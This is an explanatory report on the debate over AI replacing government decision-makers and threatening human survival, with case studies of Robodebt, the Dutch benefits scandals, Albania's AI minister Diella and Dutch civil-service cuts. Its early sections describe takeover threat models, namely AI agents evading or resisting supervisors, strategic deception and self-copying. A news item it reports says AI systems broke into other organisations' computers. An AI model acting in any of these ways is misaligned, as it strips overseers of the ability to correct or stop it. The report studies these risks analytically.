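# The public debate over AI taking over government decisions and threatening human survival

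## The two claims and how they are connected

The public debate is about two claims concerning advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that it will replace people in making government decisions. The second is that it could end human life or permanently remove human control over the future.

Someone can hold either claim without the other. A lawyer who thinks a computer should never refuse anyone a pension may regard talk of extinction as science fiction, and a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone may care little about which ministries use chatbots. But both claims are about whether humans or AI make the final decisions, and people who hold both connect them in one of three ways.

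### Three connections

In one account, governments delegate decisions to AI, each time for a decent reason, until nobody can take them back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this "passive" loss of control, a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Competition and growing trust push institutions to delegate, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque to check in practice. The most developed version of this account is called gradual disempowerment. In this version, people are replaced by AI through many separate, voluntary choices, without any seizure of power.

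A second group of people fear that AI agents, eventually superintelligent ones, will evade or resist the people supervising them and take control against human wishes. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software, accounts or other tools itself, rather than only answering questions. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

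Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that such a takeover would draw on, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to other computers. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which they note is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. Most of the findings point towards the danger, but they come from artificial set-ups and may not carry over to real use. The two available studies on self-copying contradicted each other, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) on balance pointed away from the danger. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old by the standards of the field. The review also excluded passive loss of control, so it has no bearing on the first account. Evidence for that account has to come from what governments have done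 with automated decisions.

The remaining connection is that people choose to hand control over. A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems that they judge to be aligned, meaning that the systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People dispute whether a handover would count as losing control. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which runs from explicit control, where a system follows orders to the letter, to delegated control, where it acts on what it believes people would approve of without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy treats full delegation as a loss of control because the system no longer follows anybody's instructions. An advocate of handover could reply that giving control away is different from losing it. That seems right, but it also matters a good deal whether the people who gave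 it away can get it back.

These accounts call for different remedies. Laws and staffing can slow the first. The second is largely an engineering problem. Progress on alignment would make it less likely, but would also make governments more tempted to hand decisions to AI. The accounts can also overlap. If a government has already given AI agents unrestricted access to its payment systems, a misbehaving agent has less left to take.

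### What would count as a catastrophe

Alignment is always with somebody, so an aligned system is not automatically a good one. Uuk and colleagues, for example, call a system aligned with its developers if it pursues the developers' objectives. A benefits system that cuts spending exactly as a minister wanted is aligned with the minister, whatever the claimants think of it. Alignment also differs from control, because people may be able to contain a misaligned system with enough safety measures, as Uuk and colleagues note in the same review.

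Human oversight is the practical ability of people to see, correct and stop what an AI system does. An official who has the legal power to overrule a system but no time to read the file does not have oversight in this sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, similarly describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the term more narrowly, reserving it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

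An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of humanity. A world of flourishing machines and no people would therefore be a catastrophe under Ord's definition, while Bostrom's arguably leaves the question open.

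Both definitions cover two quite different outcomes, human extinction and disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to influence the decisions that govern them, whether or not anyone dies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction; it could end in a dystopia, or in a world where humans are merely marginal. Disempowerment is existential only when it covers humanity as a whole and nobody can reverse it, and most disempowerment does not meet that standard. A claimant who cannot find a person to hear an appeal has lost some influence over a decision that governs her life, but a court or an election may restore it.

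Kasirzadeh also distinguishes two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. In the familiar one, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated material has made sensible public discussion nearly impossible, attackers use networked household devices against power grids, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they weaken it so much that a modest shock could bring it down.

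Ord would object to the category, since he holds that a true existential catastrophe is a single decisive moment. Part of that disagreement is verbal, because Kasirzadeh's account also has a decisive moment, the trigger. But she shifts the focus of prevention from the final event to the long erosion before it. This appeals to people who work on bias, surveillance or disinformation and have often heard that their concerns are less serious. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told CNN in 2023 that such concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. If Kasirzadeh is right, these problems may be early stages of what Hinton fears. The weak point in her account is that it leaves open how to set the threshold, and without one it is hard to tell a society that is approaching collapse from one that merely has a lot of problems.

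Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment both describe slow change, but the first ends in collapse. A gradually disempowered society could be orderly and even rich, though its people would have no say in how it is run.

### Five levels of delegation

"AI is taking over government" can describe anything from an official using an AI search tool to an AI ruling a country. This report compares cases using the five levels below, which are its own and have no official standing. Suppose Anna, a warehouse worker, applies for a disability benefit after a back injury.

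1. AI informs. The system summarises Anna's medical records and finds the rules that apply. A caseworker reads the file, decides, and writes to her.
2. AI drafts. The system produces a complete decision, say a refusal with reasons. It has no effect until a caseworker signs it, and the caseworker can change it or throw it away.
3. AI decides subject to appeal to a person. The system refuses the application and the refusal takes effect. An official looks at the case only if Anna appeals.
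4. AI decides finally. Anna can perhaps ask for a second look, but another AI system carries it out, and no official has the power to change the result.
5. AI sets the aims. The system determines what the benefit is for: who counts as disabled, how much the state should spend on them, and what should give way to pay for it.

At level 2 Anna loses her money only if an official acts, whereas at level 3 she has to act to get it, and she may be ill, frightened of the agency, or unaware that she can appeal. The step from level 4 to level 5 is a different kind of change, because humans lose control of the rules themselves. Level 4 is harsh, but a parliament still wrote the rules and can rewrite them.

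The official level and the real one can differ. If Anna's caseworker has two minutes for each draft and a manager who questions every departure from the system's recommendation, the office is officially at level 2 but close to level 3 in practice. The same is true if an appeal takes three years. The real level in any case depends on what a person in the process could realistically have changed.

The first claim, that AI will displace people from government decisions, is mainly about levels 3 to 5. The second claim, where it concerns government, is about level 5. The three connections are different ways of reaching that level. Governments might move up the scale one level at a time without meaning to reach the top, or they might decide to go there. A hostile superintelligence could get there without going through the levels in between.

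### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a machine that governs is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar and logician Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. In this new book, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any real computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France.

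In his article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information on production and markets and work out how a situation was likely to develop, given average human psychology. He then extended the idea to a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would cover all political decisions. Drawing on John von Neumann's theory of games, he treated politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able, without violence, to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and co-operation with its plan.

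He doubted that this would work soon, because people react to the results of the game and so change its rules. His example was the failure of the Gallup poll in that year's American presidential election. He could see only two conditions that would make such a system stable. Either most players would have to be ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or people would need enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. The second condition is close to what people now mean by a handover.

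Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He thought the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to be frightening as a future ruler. The danger he saw was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. But he also warned that a machine that can learn need not decide as its makers would have, or in a way they could accept, and that anyone who passes responsibility to it will find the responsibility coming back to them. He applied much the same warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he regarded as machines with human parts. His reassurance about machine rulers has aged badly, because it depended on the machines being crude, as he acknowledged with the qualifiers "so far" and "not yet". His worry about people using machines against other people did not depend on that.

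Neither man had a reason to expect machines to surpass their makers suddenly. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good's definition implies only that the first machine could design a better one. For an explosion, each improvement must also make the next one easy enough to find. If the problems get harder faster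 than the designers get cleverer, progress levels off. Good also attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

For decades this was a subject for specialists. It more or less became official business on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a call to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of Meta had not signed. Several hundred words of explanation would have divided the experts, but the statement is a single sentence that does not explain how extinction would happen, so people with incompatible theories could sign it. It also does not mention disempowerment. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's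 director, did mention it in the press release, but he listed it among the "immediate AI risks", separately from the threat to human existence.

The debate reached a mass audience in September 2026. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that, within days, two former Anthropic safety researchers warned that existential threats were getting too little attention and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. It also reported that both companies had disclosed two months earlier that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Social media carried the warnings well beyond the industry. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who saw them on her phone on her way home from her children's school and stopped walking a block away.

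## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Governments were automating decisions about benefits long before the warnings of September 2026. The two best-known failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, involved software far simpler than today's AI agents.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually has only the total an employer paid someone over a longer period, often a year. Officials had long compared the two sets of figures and investigated any gap before claiming money back.

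From July 2015 the Department of Human Services automated its checks on the income welfare recipients reported, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how it worked. Software spread the tax office's income figure evenly over the period it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed the government a debt, which it could take from later benefits, a tax refund or a bank account.

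An example with invented numbers shows the error. Suppose Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. He reports all of this correctly. The software averages his annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of his unemployment. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that Ben should have received only A$100 a fortnight. He gets a demand for 13 times the A$400 difference, or A$5,200, though he owes nothing.

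Averaging income is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits are casual workers or between jobs. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, gives a similar total but counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

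In July 2023 the commission reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Much of the commission's report, which Beach quotes at length, is about how the scheme went ahead despite legal warnings. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 their minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing stating that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that reached the Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. It was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that Morrison, who later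 became prime minister, knew about both the averaging and the legal advice, "chose not to inquire" why the advice had apparently changed, and allowed the Cabinet to be misled.

The commission concluded that by early 2017 it was clear the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Alan Tudge, the minister then running it, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

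An initial class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public supported a more serious allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved an additional settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. About 125,000 people have registered, according to the broadcaster SBS. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment but takes longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments and mid-2028 for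 the first individually assessed ones. Because the parties settled, no trial has tested the allegation against the officials.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family that turns out not to qualify can owe a year's payments or more at once. From 2013, the authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications officials should check. Developers trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. It learned which characteristics were associated with errors and scored new applications accordingly. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but were not told why the model had picked them.

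One of the characteristics was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The Dutch model was at level 1 on the five-level scale because it informed officials, who then made the decision. Robodebt was at level 3. A high score alone did not cost a family any money, and most of the damage came from what officials did next. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, not just the missing part, and bills could run to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A separate team of officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments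 to their customers as a group, which did not require a model.

Early on, officials estimated that about 26,000 parents had been harmed, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party won, and he stayed on as prime minister. The state promised each victim at least €30,000, but assessing the claims has taken years.

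A Dutch court had meanwhile stopped another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), on different grounds. SyRI linked government records on matters such as work, taxes, property, debts and benefits, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. Authorities had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. They kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it.

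On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but people did not automatically learn that SyRI had produced a report on them, and neither they nor the court could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal. The claimants, mostly civil society groups, did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. In the two scandals, by contrast, the courts stopped the practices only after years of harm.

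### Why the errors spread

A software error can affect every case the software handles, while a caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong. Australian officials had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 their department was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

Both governments also made individuals prove that the state was wrong. Robodebt went as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find years-old payslips, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. In the Netherlands, parents had to document every payment. The people who most needed the money were often the least able to do this, and some paid debts they did not owe because they assumed the government had calculated them correctly.

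Officials who use automated systems can show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in 1999 with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. A Dutch official who opened a file because a computer had marked it as high-risk, without knowing why, was in a similar position, though nobody has measured how much this added to the harm. Automation bias matters less for Australia's Robodebt scheme, because most of its decisions involved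 no official.

Finally, it was hard to tell who was responsible. One Australian department ran Robodebt, another was responsible for the policy and the tax office supplied the data. Tribunals repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, but they did not publish first-level decisions. The department did not appeal against these decisions, though an appeal might have produced a ruling that bound it in every case. So after one person won, the department could still send the next person the same kind of letter. Carney describes this as gaming the review system. The ombudsman and parliamentary committees did not uncover the legal flaw.

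The Dutch checks failed for related reasons. Carney summarises work by the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who points to secrecy, complicated appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and strong political pressure for strict conditions on benefits.

### The rules in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent. The important exception for welfare agencies is that a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

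The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an agency could have an official click "approve" on everything. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) therefore defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

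In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier as part of a package of changes to data law. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left this change out. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament should have its own in February. The two must then negotiate, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

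The EU's AI Act is more specific about the human's role. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. Authorities that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

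These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A Dutch-style welfare model would be a stand-alone system.

If Robodebt had been a European scheme, the AI Act probably would not have applied to it, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the technology, but it might not have stopped Robodebt either if parliament had passed a law authorising the scheme.

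### Two readings of the scandals

Some people conclude that delegating decisions to software erodes accountability, even if the software is simple. Robodebt is good evidence for this because it was so crude. Carney thinks calling it automated decision-making is a stretch, since it mostly kept an existing data comparison and removed the human investigation. Even so, it ran for more than four years, and a court ended it only because it was illegal. Carney doubts that, under the safeguards of the time, anything short of a change of government would have stopped a legal scheme that was otherwise the same.

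The reforms since then only partly reassure Carney. He argues that they have restored ways for individuals to correct errors but do much less about harm built into a whole system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their algorithms for independent experts to examine and that a public body audit automated decisions. Carney thinks the workings of a new scheme could still remain secret.

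This reading explains how the errors became so large and lasted so long, but not why anyone wanted the schemes. It also fits the Dutch case less well, because officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves, and that rule would have ruined families no matter how the authority chose which files to review.

Others see the scandals as ordinary misgovernment, in which people chose and defended the policies and computers carried them out. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the Robodebt process "malign" and argue that it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare. Whether or not anyone intended that much harm, the history of the legal advice supports their emphasis on people, because it was people who removed the warning from the Cabinet proposal. This reading also explains why two countries with such different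 technology had similar scandals, since both governments were determined to look tough on benefit fraud.

On this view the scandals are not evidence about superintelligence, and that seems right. Neither system had aims of its own, deceived its operators or resisted being switched off, so the scandals don't support the fear that AI will seize control. People who regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harm can fairly point out that these systems did harm without advanced AI.

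But the misgovernment reading does not easily explain the scale. Automation made a bad policy cheap to carry out and removed many of the people who might have obstructed it. Without automation, the Australian government would have needed officials to open hundreds of thousands of files and put their names to debts for which they had no evidence. Some would have done it, but others would have asked for payslips, as they had before, or refused, and either way the work would have gone much more slowly.

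The Australian and Dutch cases are relevant to gradual disempowerment. Both governments eventually took their decisions back from the software, but they still had officials who could assess a claim without it. A state that had dismissed those officials would find this harder, which is one reason to examine the Dutch plan of 2026 to cut 25,000 of them.

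## Albania's AI minister and the Dutch plan to cut 25,000 officials

Australian and Dutch officials ran their automated systems largely out of public view. In September 2025, by contrast, Albania's prime minister publicly announced that an AI system would join the cabinet. The Dutch plan of October 2026 would remove about 25,000 of the people who do the state's everyday work, without appointing an AI system to any office. The plan is much less well known than Albania's minister but will probably affect many more decisions.

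### Diella

Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. It answered questions and directed people to the right service. A later version spoke and appeared as an animated woman in traditional northern Albanian dress. Officials credited Diella with helping to issue about 36,600 documents, but the website's existing software produced them.

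On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has a serious corruption problem. Tirana Times noted that several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and that the mayor of Tirana, a close ally of Rama, was in jail on corruption charges. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Firstpost reported that ministries would gradually hand the job of awarding tenders to the AI, which Rama argued would remove the chance for favouritism or political interference.

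This argument has some merit. In a typical tender, an official writes a specification, companies submit bids, and a committee scores them. If software scored every bid by published criteria, the committee members would have no scores to sell. But an official could still write a specification that only one company can meet, and whoever configures the software could adjust the scoring. Automation would reduce corruption on the committee but give companies more reason to bribe the people who run the system.

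In Albania those people work for AKSHI. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest by January 2026, though prosecutors had not yet charged them. The investigation was still open at the end of Diella's first year in office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The accusations are against people rather than the software, but they involve the kind of crime that Diella was supposed to end.

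Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. For Diella, the legal answer is Rama. Tirana Times reports that Article 3 of the presidential decree appointing him as prime minister also made him directly responsible for the AI minister. Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders* reported that opposition figures such as Gazmend Bardhi called the appointment potentially unconstitutional. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could be elected to parliament, which a chatbot could not. The decree partly answers this objection, since Diella has a title but no powers of its own if Rama holds the legal responsibility. But if Diella ever awarded tenders, the prime minister would be responsible for every one of them, so procurement would remain political.

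On 18 September 2025 Rama played a video in which the avatar told parliament it was there to help people, not replace them. Opposition members protested, the session ended after 25 minutes, and 82 members of Rama's Socialist Party approved the new government without the usual debate. A month later Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", one assistant for each Socialist member. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, their intended duties include transcribing sessions, briefing members on what they missed and suggesting how to respond in debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026.

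No public record shows Diella deciding a tender. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By August 2026 IntelliNews was describing a more modest plan for Diella to eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected procurement to start using AI that autumn. In November Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

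Diella's work on the website is at most level 1 on the five-level scale, because it informs the public rather than the officials who make decisions. Helping to evaluate bids would be level 1 or 2. Awarding contracts, as Rama first promised, would be level 3 if a losing bidder could appeal to a person and level 4 if not.

So the first AI minister is weak evidence that AI is taking over government, though it may better show how politicians can use AI. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls Diella a technological spectacle and reports a worry in the region that political avatars could become scapegoats for unpopular decisions. The decree should make scapegoating harder in Albania because it names the person responsible, but a company that loses a contract may still struggle to argue with a minister it cannot question.

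### AI candidates

Diella never stood for election, but a few people have run for office on behalf of AI systems, and they did badly. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, using the image of a robot and promising to let AI guide policy. He received 4,013 votes and came last of three candidates. In the 2024 British general election the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. That year Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, saying he would leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC. He won 327 of roughly 11,000 votes in the primary, after OpenAI had cut off his access to ChatGPT for breaking its rules on campaigning.

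Others never reached a ballot paper, including SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and Leader Lars in Denmark. We can learn little from these results about what voters would think of a capable AI system, because most of the candidates were novelties with no party behind them, and such candidates usually lose. The legal position is more informative, because Matsuda, Endacott and Miller were all people who stood in their own names and promised to follow a machine. If one of them had won, he could have broken that promise, and voters could have held him responsible whether he kept it or not.

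### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the Dutch state secretary responsible for making government more effective, sent parliament the *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), a progress letter that promises a "simpler, smarter and smaller" state. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026), central government had the equivalent of 160,016 full-time staff at the end of 2025, and the cabinet wants to save €901 million in 2027, rising to about €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The cabinet estimates that this means about 25,000 fewer jobs, or 15.6 per cent.

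The police and defence are exempt. Ministries, inspectorates and agencies that carry out policy, such as those that pay benefits, will take most of the cuts. Many organisations would lose about 20 per cent of their staff, some about 45 per cent, and one as much as 60 per cent. The largest figures are partly due to temporary budgets that were going to expire anyway.

Headlines called the plan "AI-led", but the government has not said how many of the jobs AI is supposed to replace. Its targets for using AI are due in early 2027, so the cuts came before the AI plan, as Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch government jobs*. To help justify the target for cuts, Van der Burg cited several non-binding motions in which parliament had asked for a 20 per cent rise in government productivity through AI, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026).

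The rest of the plan is more conventional. The cabinet wants to standardise IT systems, buy supplies jointly, use less office space, close some of its 176 advisory bodies and abolish 500 rules a year. Van der Burg expects the biggest gain to come from simpler policies with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). Simpler rules are also easier to automate, and they could help claimants, who often struggle with complicated forms. But fewer exceptions leave officials less room to help someone whose case does not fit, as with the simple all-or-nothing rule behind the childcare benefits scandal.

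The government's own review gives reason to doubt that technology will be enough. It puts general efficiency gains at no more than 0.5 per cent a year, which would provide about a third of the savings. The other two thirds require the state to change or stop some of its activities. The review also found that earlier digitisation projects had not cut staff and costs as expected, because new responsibilities, extra capacity and contractors absorbed some of the gains.

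Previous cabinets also promised a smaller civil service, yet staffing grew by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025. In an answer to parliament in May, Van der Burg (2026) attributed the growth partly to extra tasks, including the energy transition and "redress operations", in which officials repair the state's own large mistakes. The best known of these operations compensates victims of the childcare benefits scandal.

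*Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the opposition MP Mohammed Mohandis called the letter an empty shell because it contained a number but no hard choices. Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK compared the plan to a wrecking ball. Renilde Huizenga of D66, the prime minister's party, was less worried and argued that simpler procedures could give officials more time for individual circumstances. In NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen*, the journalist Tom Lash objected that the government was removing the money before working out where it could be more efficient. According to *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg* (Van Trigt, 2026), Van der Burg's position is that the state must invest first and can save afterwards.

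Some of the affected agencies are already short of staff. *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, published by Joop, an opinion site critical of the plan, points out that the tax authority often cannot collect everything it is owed and that people wait a long time for the benefits agency UWV to reassess their disability claims. These shortages make the cuts riskier, but they are also an argument for AI, because someone who has waited a year for a decision may not mind much if software prepared it.

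### Comparable cuts in Britain and the United States

A cut of the same proportion would mean about 75,000 jobs in Britain and 150,000 in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). About twice that many American federal employees left their jobs in 2025, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set out to shrink the workforce. The American case shows that a government can lose staff quickly without first having AI that does their work, but it doesn't show whether the government can still do that work afterwards.

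Britain's civil service has grown by more than a third in a decade, to over 500,000 people. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI or other digital tools could do better, faster and to the same standard. In the same week his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the number of civil servants would fall. The opposition Conservatives want to reverse the growth, and Reform UK promises deeper cuts.

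Carrying this out has been slower. In October 2026 the Treasury listed £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, but gave no figure for AI's contribution. To limit AI's environmental impact, official guidance told civil servants to use it only when they needed it and not to thank it, until Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, intervened that month. In February 2025 nearly 10 per cent of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records for AI to summarise.

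### How much work AI can save

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, made one of the most optimistic estimates. In July 2024 it argued that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. If this is right, the Dutch target of 15.6 per cent is easily achievable. But critics objected to the institute's use of AI in its analysis. The output of a language model asked which tasks AI can do doesn't measure how much time workers save by using it.

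The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar-looking figure using a different method. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) describes how the institute matched survey data on how public employees spend their time with the abilities of generative AI. The institute found that AI could support activities taking up about 41 per cent of that time. This does not mean that 41 per cent of the staff are unnecessary. Teachers had the largest share of time exposed to AI, at 49 per cent, and few people think that schools could manage with half as many teachers.

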